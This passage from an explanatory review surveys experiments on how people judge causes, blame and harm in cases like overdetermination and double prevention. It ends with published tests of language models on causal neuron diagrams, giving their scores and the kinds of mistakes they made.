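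Reuter and colleagues also varied how good or bad the effect was by having the double log-in delete either virus-laden spam or important customer emails. When nobody had broken a rule and the women logged in together, deleting the spam barely changed the answers. Deleting the customer emails reduced the share of people answering "both" from 81.5% to 48.6% and raised the share answering "neither" from 11.1% to 43.2%. The bad outcome made people less willing to call an innocent employee its cause, which is again the opposite of what someone applying the outcome rule would do.

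Losing the customer emails changed who counted as a cause but not how much blame people gave. Another 739 participants rated each log-in from −3 (very blameworthy) to 3 (very praiseworthy). When no rule was broken, the average ratings stayed close to zero even if the company lost the emails. When Zoe broke the rule and the effect was neutral, her log-in averaged −2.00, while the log-in by Alice, who had followed the policy, averaged 1.43.

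The experiment cannot distinguish between three possible explanations for why the broken rule mattered so much. One is that people pick out abnormal events as causes, and breaking a rule is abnormal. Another is that people first want to blame the rule-breaker and then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Participants may also have assumed that Zoe rarely logged in during the morning, so that her unusual log-in coincided with the unusual email.

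### Rules and rare events when either cause is enough

Breaking a rule may not have the same effect in cases of overdetermination. In Alice and Zoe's case, both log-ins were necessary for the computer to send the email. If either had been enough, the computer would have sent the email even if Zoe had not broken the rule, and people might have been less inclined to single her out.

Research on rare events gives some reason to expect this. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* sets out two predictions, drawn from earlier work, for situations in which either of two events is enough:

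- People will rate an event as less of a cause when it is rarer.
- The rarity of the other event will not affect that rating.

The first prediction is a problem for at least one theory of how normality influences causal judgment, that of Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock. To see whether an event was necessary, we have to imagine a different situation, and their theory counts the event as a cause if that situation is more normal than the actual one. Suppose a player draws a green ball and a blue ball, and either one alone would have won a dollar. To see whether the green ball was necessary, we have to imagine that the player drew neither.

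If the draws are independent and each colour has a 50% chance, drawing neither is as likely as drawing both, at 25% each. If green has only a 10% chance, the probability of drawing neither rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and that of drawing both falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The imagined situation (neither) is then nine times as likely as the actual one (both), so the rare green ball should qualify as a cause more easily, but earlier work predicts that people will rate it lower.

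These predictions concern rarity rather than wrongdoing, but theories that explain Zoe's case by abnormality treat rule-breaking as one kind of abnormal event. On those theories, if Erik broke a rule by shooting and Fay did not, people might see his shot as less of a cause than hers but still blame him more. Someone who used causal ratings to measure blame would then rank the two shooters in the wrong order.

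### How far an agent is from making a difference

The but-for test gives the same answer whether someone was one change or ten changes away from making a difference, but people seem to distinguish such cases. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) studies how they do this and begins with a real police siege in London. Three marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police, and a post-mortem found that any one of the wounds could have killed him.

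An agent is pivotal if the outcome would have been different had that agent alone acted differently. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of causal responsibility based on how far an agent is from being pivotal:

Responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the agent. If the agent is already pivotal, N is 0 and the agent's responsibility is 1. An agent who is not an actual cause has a responsibility of 0.

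Suppose a committee elects a candidate by 11 votes to 0. If Fred, one of the voters, had voted the other way, the candidate would still have won by 10 to 1. His vote is decisive only if the other ten are split evenly, which means changing five of them. N is 5, so Fred's responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, changing any one vote for the winner would reverse the result, so each of those six voters has a responsibility of 1.

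The six winning voters' responsibilities add up to 6, so the voters do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them. Each marksman in the siege has a responsibility of 1/3, because two other shots would have to be removed before his made the difference. Erik and Fay each have a responsibility of 1/2.

### Testing the measure in team games

Researchers have tested this measure in team games, where the rules make clear what each player could have changed. In an earlier experiment, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado asked teams of four to estimate the number of triangles in a complicated figure. The measure explained ratings of responsibility better than a simple test of whether each player had made a difference. But participants also gave more blame to players whose guesses were further from the right answer, even when the extra error had no effect on the result.

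People may simply divide responsibility among everyone who failed. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) designed games that distinguish this idea from the pivotality measure. In one game, a team wins only if C succeeds, D succeeds, and at least one of A and B succeeds. B is a substitute for A because either can fill the same role, while C is a complement because the team needs C's success as well as A's or B's.

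Suppose that A fails, the team loses, and exactly one other player succeeds:

- **If C succeeded:** A's success would have mattered if D had also succeeded. This takes one change, so A's responsibility is 1/2.
- **If B succeeded:** A's success would have mattered only if C and D had succeeded and B had failed. This takes three changes, so A's responsibility is 1/4.

Three players failed in both cases, so dividing responsibility equally among them would give A the same share. But participants blamed A more when C had succeeded. So when they judged other players, they considered how the contributions fitted together, not just how many players had failed.

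One result did not fit the formula. When all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although each player was two changes away from being pivotal. Zultan and colleagues suggested that people also consider how many ways a player could have become pivotal. With two changes, A becomes pivotal only if C and D succeed, whereas C becomes pivotal if D succeeds along with either A or B.

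Lagnado and colleagues then tested a broader explanation with 40 participants, who rated a player's responsibility for a team's result on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". One set of four results kept the rules of the game the same and varied how far the player was from being pivotal.

| Changes needed to make the player pivotal | Responsibility by the formula | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
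| 2 | 1/3 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 57.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 82.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 90.0 |

Participants held players more responsible the closer they came to being pivotal. The clearest difference was between pivotal and non-pivotal players. Players one change away from being pivotal were rated only slightly higher than players two changes away. Participants also gave substantial responsibility to players who had made no difference to the outcome. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, regard the failure to explain such ratings as a major limitation of models that link responsibility only to whether someone's contribution changed the outcome.

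Lagnado and colleagues' explanation adds criticality, which is how important a player seems to the team before anyone has acted. A player whose success is essential is fully critical, while two players who can substitute for each other share their criticality. When two changes were needed, more critical players received an average rating of 54.2 and less critical players 31.4. When one change was needed, the averages were 66.4 and 25.1.

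Across all the games, the pivotality formula alone correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings, and adding criticality raised the correlation to 0.90. Combining criticality with a yes-or-no test of whether the player was pivotal gave almost the same correlation, 0.89. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people consider both counterfactual difference and criticality, but weaker evidence that they count changes as the formula does.

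These were harmless games in which teammates had the same aims and information. Lagnado and colleagues caution that the formula measures causal responsibility and leaves out intentions, which strongly affect blame. The formula predicts that Erik is less causally responsible for a death when Fay also fires, but not that people will think him less wicked.

### Punishing one member of a group

Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) studied killings instead of games in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*. In their first experiment, 1,002 people read four stories and rated how much punishment one character deserved. The character acted alone in half of the design and in a group in the other half. In one story, Stacey notices that a climbing harness is faulty, straps Kate into it anyway, and asks her to climb first. Kate falls to her death. In the group version, Stacey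 does this with two friends.

Participants recommended less punishment for a member of a group that killed someone than for a lone killer. The odds of a harsher rating were about 1.8 times as high for the lone killer when the killing was intentional and about 1.5 times as high when it was accidental. For failed murder attempts, there was practically no difference.

The reduction for group members appeared only when somebody died. If people had excused group members because their friends had pressured them, they should have excused failed attempts too. The pattern of punishment ratings therefore suggests, as Keshmirian and colleagues conclude, that people thought each member had contributed less to the death. However, people recommended more punishment for groups than for individuals when the act was innocent and caused no harm, which the researchers had not predicted.

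A second experiment, with 752 people, compared less serious harms, such as breaking someone's leg, with offensive acts that had no victim, such as eating a dead person's flesh. The reduction in punishment for groups was much smaller in the victimless cases, and a further experiment with 479 people confirmed this. Participants also rated blame, partly to check whether they were recommending less punishment only because it is impractical to punish several people. The blame ratings suggested that this was not the reason, although they did not match the punishment ratings exactly.

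These studies provide only partial evidence about overdetermination. The harness story does not establish that Stacey could have strapped Kate in by herself, or that the others would have done so without her. People might punish group members less because each contributed only part, or because none was necessary. An experiment on Erik and Fay would have to state that each bullet was enough by itself.

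The leniency also conflicts with some criminal law. Many US states treat everyone who takes part in a felony as causally responsible for a resulting death, and don't reduce anyone's share because others were involved. A language model that assigned less punishment to group members would resemble these participants, though the absence of such leniency might reflect the law.

### Why "cause" cannot stand in for "harm"

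Of these experiments, those by Keshmirian and colleagues also come closest to measuring harm directly. Participants in their second experiment rated how harmful the act was on a 100-point scale. The ratings for group and solo acts differed by about half a point, and the statistical estimates suggest any real difference was under two points. Participants therefore punished group members less even though they did not judge the act to be less harmful.

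But people can call a group's act harmful without thinking that any one member harmed the victim, as in Feit's plural harm. The participants did not say whether the victim would have been better off without Stacey's part in the group's act. Cushman's participants rated wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment, Reuter and colleagues' participants named causes and rated blame, and participants in the team-game experiments rated the players' responsibility. These experiments do not show whether ordinary people share the counterfactual comparative account of harm.

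Answers about causes cannot fill the gap, partly because "cause" already suggests accountability to many people. In *Mutual entailment between causation and responsibility*, Sytsma, Willemsen and Reuter (2023) asked 71 people to rate whether statements were contradictory, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). A typical statement was that Brian caused a patient to get worse, "but by that I am not saying that Brian is responsible". Such statements averaged 6.57, compared with 1.84 for statements that someone had caused an outcome but had not necessarily wanted it.

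If "Carla caused the death" partly means that she is accountable for it, then anyone who says it is judging her as well as what caused the death. "Harm" does not always imply accountability, since a boulder can harm a hiker.

How much an action caused an outcome can also differ from how responsible the person is for it. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) studied how people judge actions that would have succeeded in a wider or narrower range of circumstances. One example is a doctor choosing between two drugs for an illness from which 20% of untreated patients recover. The first drug cures 60% of patients whatever their underlying condition. The second cures everyone with one condition but does nothing for those with another. If the patient happens to have the condition that the second drug cures, that drug raises the chance of recovery more,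 but a doctor who chose the first drug relied less on luck.

In an experiment that kept the overall chance of success and the agent's skill constant, people held agents more responsible when their actions would have worked in more circumstances, but did not rate causal strength higher. Since such similar questions can produce different results, a question about harm needs its own experiment.

Unlike causation, harm may also depend on how well off the person would otherwise have been. On the counterfactual comparative account, Ben's second vial matters to whether Anna harmed her uncle, but not to whether she killed him.

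To test whether ordinary people agree, an experimenter could tell them Anna's story with or without Ben. Separate groups would judge whether her poison killed the uncle, whether her act left him worse off, whether she harmed him, and how much blame she deserves. If adding Ben lowered the ratings for "worse off" and "harmed" by similar amounts, the everyday concept of harm would look comparative. If ratings for "harmed" stayed as high as those for "killed", a causal account would fit better. Another version could keep Ben and the poison but make Anna's mistake innocent. If ratings for "harmed" then fell along with blame while those for "killed" did not, people would be using "harmed" partly to condemn her.

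## Experiments with people on double prevention

The but-for test gives the same result for both agents in double prevention, so anyone who judges them differently must be using some other information. *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) uses a nearly harmless example. Mike accidentally knocks against a bottle. Jack is about to catch it when Peter accidentally bumps into him, so the bottle falls and spills.

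The spill depended on both men, yet people tend to say that Mike caused it and Peter did not. Henne and O'Neill confirmed this difference in four experiments and three supplementary ones.

*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) used the story again in an experiment with 626 people. Each participant read one version and rated one statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). In the version closest to the original, ratings averaged 0.80 for the statement that Mike's knock caused the spill and 0.44 for the matching statement about Peter, which is closer to undecided than to strong disagreement.

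The gap depends partly on what people think about. In one of Henne and O'Neill's experiments, 408 people watched a video of objects with the same causal structure. Some then described what had happened, while others imagined what would have happened without the double preventer. O'Neill, Quillien and Henne (2022), in *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention*, fitted a model to the ratings. For people who described what had happened, its estimates were 0.89 for the productive cause and 0.44 for the double preventer. For those who imagined the alternative, they were 0.78 and 0.59. Henne and O'Neill also found that people were less likely to agree that the outcome depended on the double preventer, which explained part of the gap.

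### Two concepts of cause

Hall's distinction between production and dependence may describe how ordinary people think about causes. Someone who thinks of causes as producing their effects looks for a transfer of force and would name only Mike, while someone who thinks of causes counterfactually would name both men.

*Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) proposed that people use both concepts of causation and rely more on dependence when they think about goals. Someone with a goal would often have reached it by another route, so the physical details of the actual route matter less. On this view, people should readily call a double preventer a cause if the act was deliberate but not if accidental.

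Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. Lombrozo describes one in which most participants denied that removing a barrier from a marble's path had caused the marble to knock over a coin. In another, someone removed a barrier in front of a train, which then demolished a house of cards, and participants gave that person an average causal rating above 6 out of 7.

Lombrozo tested the role of intention with 64 people and two stories. In one, a woman throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. A man starts to pull out the power cord, but a second woman steps on it, and the music plays. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to say that each person had caused the outcome. Across all versions, the average rating was 5.08 for the productive cause (here, the first woman), 4.66 for the double preventer (the second woman) and 1.41 for the person who failed to stop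 the outcome (the man).

Participants rated the thrower reliably higher than the woman who stepped on the cord when both acted by accident, but the ratings did not reliably differ when both acted deliberately. The pattern was the same in both stories, but only 16 people judged each combination of intentions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

In *Revisiting causal pluralism*, Thanawala and Erb (2024) question whether intention affects causal judgments by shifting attention to dependence. Their earlier conference paper, also called *Revisiting Causal Pluralism*, reports two experiments with 400 and 450 people. Acting deliberately raised the causal ratings of both the productive cause and the double preventer. This looks more like a general tendency to see deliberate acts as causes than a switch between two concepts of causation.

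### Forces, and the choice between "cause" and "allow"

Force theory explains the productive concept differently. In *Causal reasoning with forces*, Wolff and Barbey (2015) propose that people understand causal words by simulating forces between an affector, which acts, and a patient, which it acts on. Three features of the situation determine which word fits.

| Word | Did the patient already tend towards the result? | Did the affector push the same way? | Did the result come about? |
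|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | No | No | Yes |
| Help, allow or enable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent | Yes | No | No |

A bottle standing on a bar has no tendency to fall, so Mike's knock fits "cause". The bottle is already falling when Peter acts, which fits "allow" better. But Lombrozo notes that researchers have extended the theory to treat the removal of an existing force as a cause, so Peter's bump can also count as a cause.

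Wolff and Barbey describe a rival theory, based on structural equations, that shows why both words can seem apt. Suppose Peter's bump prevents the catch and the catch would have prevented the spill:

- Catch = not bump
- Spill = not catch, and therefore spill = bump

An equation with only one factor on the right corresponds to "cause". If the spill also needs another condition X, the equation becomes spill = bump and X, which corresponds to "allow". Here X is Mike's knock. Someone who takes the knock for granted could say that Peter caused the spill, while someone who keeps it in mind could say that Peter allowed it.

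The wording of the question therefore matters. In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues asked people only whether Peter had "caused" the spill. A low rating could come from someone who thinks he made no difference, or from someone who thinks he made a difference but would say he "allowed" the spill.

### Imagining some alternatives more than others

Newer counterfactual theories try to explain the gap with a single concept of cause. According to these theories, people imagine several ways events could have gone and consider how closely the outcome correlates with each act across them. The beer never spills without Mike's knock, while Peter's bump makes a difference only if Mike knocks the bottle and Jack reaches for it.

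The counterfactual effect size model turns this into a number. The strength of a cause C of an effect E is:

κ = √[P(C)(1 − P(C)) / (P(E)(1 − P(E)))] × [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)]

The probabilities stand for how often each event occurs in the situations people imagine. The last bracket gives the difference C makes to how often E occurs. The square root rescales this difference so that κ is the correlation between C and E.

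If Mike's knock, Jack's reach and Peter's bump each occur independently in half of the imagined situations, the eight possible combinations are equally common. The bottle spills in three of them, because it spills whenever Mike knocks it, unless Jack reaches for it and Peter does not bump him.

- **Mike:** The bottle spills in three of the four combinations with his knock and none of the four without it. The difference is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75.
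- **Peter:** The bottle spills in two of the four combinations with his bump and one of the four without it. The difference is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The square root is √[0.25 / (0.375 × 0.625)], or about 1.03, for both men. Mike's strength is therefore 0.77 and Peter's 0.26, although the actual spill depended on both. Changing what people imagine can narrow this gap or reverse it:

| Share of imagined situations with Mike's knock | With Jack's reach | With Peter's bump | Mike's strength | Peter's strength |
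|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

If people nearly always imagine Jack reaching for the bottle, Peter's interference matters more often. If they also treat Mike's knock as almost fixed, whether the bottle spills depends mainly on what Peter does.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers usually estimate the probabilities from the same causal ratings they want to explain, so a good fit is not strong evidence by itself. O'Neill, Quillien and Henne found that the effect size model fitted the video ratings best if people mostly imagined all three events happening as they had. The alternative necessity-sufficiency model implied that people often imagined the productive cause absent. Both models reproduced the main pattern in the ratings, but with different accounts of what people imagined.

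Cases where force and imagination lead to opposite predictions provide better evidence. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) compared actions with inactions. In one story, a motorboat starts if its motor is in the lock position, and its owner either moves the motor into that position or finds it there and leaves it alone. Across three such stories, 806 people agreed more strongly that the action was a cause (6.25 out of 7) than that the inaction was (5.75).

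Both theories can explain this, because actions transfer force and people find it easier to imagine an action not happening. When Henne and colleagues added a second factor that was enough to produce the outcome by itself, participants rated the inaction as more of a cause than the action. Counterfactual models predict this reversal in overdetermined cases, but the force theory does not, because an inaction transfers no force in either version.

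### The order of events

Thanawala and Erb found that people can give an accidental double preventer higher causal ratings than a deliberate productive cause if the order of events changes. This is a problem for Lombrozo's account, on which people should be reluctant to call an accidental double preventer a cause.

In the story, a worker at a shipping facility puts a package without the required label on a conveyor belt. A second worker turns on a scanner that would block the package, and a third disconnects the scanner from the power. The package arrives.

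| Order of the three acts | Whom participants favoured as the cause |
|---|---|
| Scanner on, package sent, scanner disconnected | Double preventer |
| Package sent, scanner on, scanner disconnected | Double preventer |
| Scanner on, scanner disconnected, package sent | Productive cause |
| Package sent, scanner disconnected, scanner on | Productive cause |

In the last row, the double preventer acts after the productive cause but still receives lower ratings, so a simple preference for later acts cannot explain this result.

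*A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, a 2025 reply by Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, argues that people tend to keep early events as they were and imagine later ones differently. In the last row, the final event is the attempt to turn on the scanner. If people imagine that attempt not happening, the package arrives whether or not anyone has disconnected the power, so disconnecting it seems to matter little.

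Quillien and colleagues added this assumption to the effect size model. The best-fitting version left the first event unchanged with a probability of 0.92, the second with 0.71 and the third with 0.17. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings and favoured the right person in all four orders. A version in which people prefer later causes had a correlation of 0.81 and got the last row wrong. On a test of how well the models would predict new ratings, the first version's advantage was only about one and a half times its standard error. The second version's wrong prediction in the last row is therefore stronger evidence against it than its lower overall fit.

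Thanawala and Erb had already objected to counterfactual explanations. Nearly all their participants correctly said that the package would not have arrived if nobody had sent it, even in conditions where they gave the sender low causal ratings. This result counts against the but-for test as a theory of what people mean by "cause". It does not refute the newer models, because an act can be necessary for an outcome and still have low causal strength if it often fails to produce the outcome in other imagined situations. For the top row, in many of those situations the package is on the belt and the scanner still works.

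Thanawala and Erb suggest that a double preventer seems ineffective if nobody yet sees the scanner as a threat to the package, as when a worker disconnects the scanner before the package is on the belt. Quillien and colleagues offer a similar explanation in their reply. They say that people in that condition may not imagine the scanner blocking the package, which would make the double preventer's contribution small in their model too.

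Order alone does not determine the judgment. In the bottle story, Mike acts first, Jack second and Peter last, and people favour Mike. The table's second row has the same order, but participants there favoured the double preventer. A counterfactual model can fit both results by assuming that people see the events in the two stories as normal to different degrees, but that assumption needs a separate test.

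### How normal the rescue would have been

In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues tested the role of normality. They call an event normal if it happens often or conforms to norms, and people tend to imagine normal events happening. If a rescue would have been normal, people should imagine it often and see the person who stopped it as more of a cause. Earlier work had varied how normal the causes themselves were, such as whether Zoe was allowed to log in. This experiment varied how normal it would have been for Jack, who never touched the bottle, to save it.

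In one version, Jack is a skilled juggler who can easily reach the bottle. In another, he is slow and can hardly reach it. In both, Peter deliberately pushes him.

| Version | Mike | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Catch is easy, Peter pushes deliberately | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Catch is difficult, Peter pushes deliberately | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The gap was 0.09 when the catch was easy and 0.27 when it was difficult. Some readers may have doubted that a slow Jack would have caught the bottle, even though they were told he was about to grasp it. But that doubt would also be a judgment about what might have happened, so a purely productive account still would not explain the gap.

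A second experiment, with about 2,000 people, used five new stories. In one, paperwork always makes James tired in the afternoon. He orders coffee after lunch, but a barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaf, and he gets tired. In one version of the story James drinks coffee every day, and in the other he almost never does.

When the possible preventer was normal, as with daily coffee, the double preventer averaged 0.82 across the stories and the productive cause 0.67. When the possible preventer was abnormal, the averages were 0.71 and 0.73 respectively. The pooled evidence for the shift was only moderate because the stories varied widely. In four of the five, participants clearly favoured the double preventer when the possible preventer was normal. In a story about lactose, they favoured the double preventer in both versions.

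These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people look only for a transfer of force. They also undermine the generalisation that people discount double preventers. People may see Hugh as more of a cause if he holds back a lifeguard on duty than if he holds back a passer-by who rarely swims.

### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Spilled drinks and sleepy afternoons say little about how people classify harm. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, studied injuries. Philosophers usually divide conduct into doing harm and allowing it, but Barry and colleagues argue that double preventers belong in a third category, enabling harm. They used four stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom:

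- **Push:** John pushes the cart.
- **Stayback:** John could put a rock in the cart's way but does not.
- **Interpose:** John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way.
- **Remove:** John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart.

Interpose and Remove are both cases of double prevention, because John eliminates something that would have saved Tom. On Barry and Øverland's earlier view, someone does harm if their action starts a complete causal process that leads to the harm. Someone enables harm if their action is relevant to it but no complete process connects the two. Someone allows harm if they are relevant to it only through what they failed to do.

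Each story had two versions. In one, John knows that Tom will get hurt and could easily avoid it. In the other, he does not know and could not be expected to. Each of the three experiments had 240 participants, 30 per version. When the only choices were doing and allowing, 63% said that John did harm by removing the rock if he knew, but only 20% said so if he did not. The percentages in the table come from the second experiment, which added enabling as a choice. The last column comes from the third, in which people rated from 1 to 7 whether John should compensate Tom.

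| Story | John's knowledge | Doing | Allowing | Enabling | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Knows | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push | Does not know | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback | Knows | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback | Does not know | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose | Knows | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose | Does not know | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove | Knows | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.87 |
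| Remove | Does not know | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.50 |

Enabling was the most common answer in every version of Interpose and Remove, but when John knowingly removed the rock, it received only one more response than doing harm. More than half the participants also chose enabling when John unknowingly pushed the cart, although his push led directly to the injury. People may therefore use "enabling" partly as a milder word for someone innocent.

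The compensation ratings show a clearer pattern. Participants expected almost the same compensation from a knowing double preventer as from someone who knowingly pushed the cart. They treated an unknowing double preventer like someone who unknowingly failed to help, and expected much more from an unknowing pusher. Whether John physically produced the harm therefore made a large difference only when he did not know what he was doing.

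Neither the but-for test nor the outcome rule can explain this, because Tom's injury depended on John's act in Push, Interpose and Remove, and Tom was equally hurt in all three. But participants did not rate whether John had left Tom worse off, so the experiments do not test the counterfactual comparative account.

### The person who orders an attack and the person who carries it out

A hired killing raises the same puzzle about two necessary acts as double prevention, though it is not an example of it. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which an instigator tells an executor to attack someone. In the first, 90 people read about a man who gives another man instructions for attacking a woman, who dies of her injuries. The executor says he would not have attacked her without the instructions.

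Participants rated how much each man was a cause, how blameworthy he was and how much punishment he deserved. Cheung and colleagues converted the ratings into percentages split between the executor and the instigator. The executor's share was 58.4% for cause, 54.2% for blame and 54.4% for punishment.

The executor acted last and touched the victim, so the second study, with 256 people, added a later event. In one story, the victim survives the attack with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall that the injury causes. Participants then rated both men as less of a cause and less deserving of punishment. They still judged the executor more harshly, so the order of events cannot fully explain why people judge the two men differently.

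The third study, with 136 people, specified what each man intended. When the instigator asked the executor only to "rough up" the victim, participants judged the executor more harshly than the instigator on all three measures. When the instigator ordered a killing, the difference between the men was no longer reliable. The fourth study, with 384 people, again found that an instigator's intention to kill narrowed the difference, and also that an executor's intention to kill widened it. The third study was too small to rule out this second effect.

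The fourth study also included but-for questions. Participants put the chance of the outcome at 14.8% without the instigator and 22.6% without the executor. They therefore considered the instigator more necessary, but they rated the executor as more of a cause. Cheung and colleagues conclude that something other than counterfactual reasoning, such as the executor's use of force, must explain the difference in causal ratings.

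That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A violent attack is much more likely to injure the victim than an order to attack, which may have no effect. A model that compares many imagined situations could therefore link the injury more closely to the attacker than to the person who gave the order, even if people regard the attacker as easier to replace.

Participants thought the executor was replaceable, putting the chance that the instigator would have asked someone else at 68.6% on average. Those who considered this more likely rated the instigator as more of a cause and more to blame, but none of the answers to the counterfactual questions reliably predicted participants' ratings of the executor. The executor's position resembles Anna's when Ben is standing by, and there is no sign here that people excused him for being replaceable. This evidence comes from an exploratory analysis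 of what participants assumed, not from an experiment that varied whether the executor had a replacement.

Judging the executor more harshly also departs from the law. US and UK law generally treats a person who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer, and often more so.

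## Tests of whether language models identify causes correctly

The experiments on people measured participants' ratings, so no answer could be wrong. To score a language model, researchers need an answer key, so they must first decide what counts as a cause. Some take the key from philosophers' verdicts, others from the majority view in experiments, and others from the but-for test. The score for the same reasoning can therefore depend on which key they use.

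Early results conflicted. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues' *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* found that OpenAI's GPT models outperformed earlier methods on counterfactual questions. The same year, Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" that repeat causal links from their training text without reasoning about them.

Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that the counterfactual questions were simple. Each typically gave one premise and asked what would have happened without it. Such a question has no backup like Ben, so the but-for test and the actual-cause rule give the same answer, and we can't tell from a high score which one a model's answers follow.

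### Turning a diagram into a prompt

Philosophers often reduce a causal story to a neuron diagram, a device that David Lewis popularised. Each circle represents an event that either happens or does not. An arrow means that one event triggers another, and a line ending in a dot means that one event blocks another. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) tests models on 25 of these diagrams, written out as text, by having them find the causes of the final event. The events are named with letters, so a model cannot rely on cues such as the word "poison".

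The table paraphrases their prompt for early preemption, next to the matching steps in the story of Anna and Ben.

| Rule in the prompt | Matching step in the story |
|---|---|
| If C happens at time 1, D happens at time 2 | If Anna pours in her poison, her uncle drinks it |
| If D happens at time 2, E happens at time 3 | If he drinks it, he dies |
| If A happens at time 1, B happens at time 2, unless C happens at time 1 | If Ben is standing by, he poisons the coffee, unless Anna already has |
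| If B happens at time 2, E happens at time 3 | If Ben poisons the coffee, the uncle dies |
| C and A both happen at time 1 | Anna pours, and Ben is standing by |

The prompt then asks whether E happens and what caused it to happen or not. C triggers D, and D triggers E, so E happens. A would have triggered B, but C blocks it. The correct answer is that C caused E through D, and A was not a cause. Under the but-for test, C would wrongly not count as a cause, as in Anna's case.

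Vervoort and Nikolaev propose a definition of "cause" that gives the correct answer for every diagram in their set. For an event with one onward connection, the definition is the plain but-for test. C has two, because it triggers D and blocks B. One then removes such an event from its most direct route to the outcome but keeps its blocking effects. With C removed from that route and B still blocked, E does not happen, so C is a cause. Similar reasoning made Carla's poison an actual cause.

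### Scores on the 25 diagrams

In July 2023, GPT-3.5 found the right causes in only one diagram, and its answers about whether the final event happened were close to guesswork. Later models did better.

| Model | Tested | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By March 2024 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | February 2025 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
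| o3-mini | February 2025 | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. GPT-4 could reason at length and name causes from any stage. The three later models had to answer in a sentence or two, without showing their reasoning, and name only the earliest causes, which are often the hardest to identify. These differences may partly explain why o3-mini scored below the older GPT-4.

The models also made different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's partly correct answers often included one event too many, while Gemini's often left one out. On the preemption diagram, o3-mini named both A and C as causes, which amounts to saying that Ben, who stood nearby with a vial he didn't use, helped to kill the uncle. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 left A out. All the models did worse on the most complicated diagrams, which had no counterpart in the philosophical literature.

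Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the low scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### Two versions of double prevention

Two of the diagrams show double prevention. In the standard one, A leads to E unless D happens, and B leads to D unless C happens. The drowning has the same structure, where A is Greg's push, B is the lifeguard setting off, C is Hugh holding the lifeguard back, D is the rescue and E is the drowning. A, B and C all happen, so D does not happen and E does. The correct answer is that A and C caused E.

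In the other diagram, C both creates a threat and removes it. Suppose a burglar climbs a fence to steal some silver, and his climb sets off an alarm that scares him away. The alarm helped save the silver, but it would be odd to say the climb did, since there would have been no threat without the burglar. The answer key therefore leaves C out and gives A as the only cause at the earliest stage.

| Model | Standard version (key: A and C) | Self-cancelling threat (key: A) |
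|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, by March 2024 | A and C | Wrongly concluded that E does not happen |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, February 2025 | A and C | A |
| DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | A and C | A and C |
| o3-mini, February 2025 | Wrongly concluded that E does not happen | Wrongly concluded that E does not happen |

GPT-4 correctly worked out that the threat to E never arrived, but then treated its absence as the reason E failed to happen. In the burglar's story, this would be like concluding that the silver is missing because nobody stole it. The mistake had little to do with subtle questions about causation.

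DeepSeek-R1's answer is easier to defend. C triggered the alarm, the alarm removed the threat, and the absence of the threat allowed E. If causation always passed along such a chain, C would be a cause of E. The answer key is correct only if causation does not always do so, a view that is common among philosophers but disputed.

The but-for test gives the right answer for both diagrams. In the standard version, without C, the rescue would have happened and E would not have. In the other version, without C, the threat would never have arisen and E would still have happened. A model that uses only the but-for test could therefore answer both correctly and still fail on the Anna case.

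### Correct answers and humanlike answers

GPT-4's published answers come from a single run of less than an hour, though Vervoort and Nikolaev say its replies changed little over time. They took the correct answers from a reference book by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall where they could, and otherwise relied on their own judgment. They also found their definition by testing candidates on these diagrams, so its agreement with the correct answers is not independent evidence for the definition or the answers.

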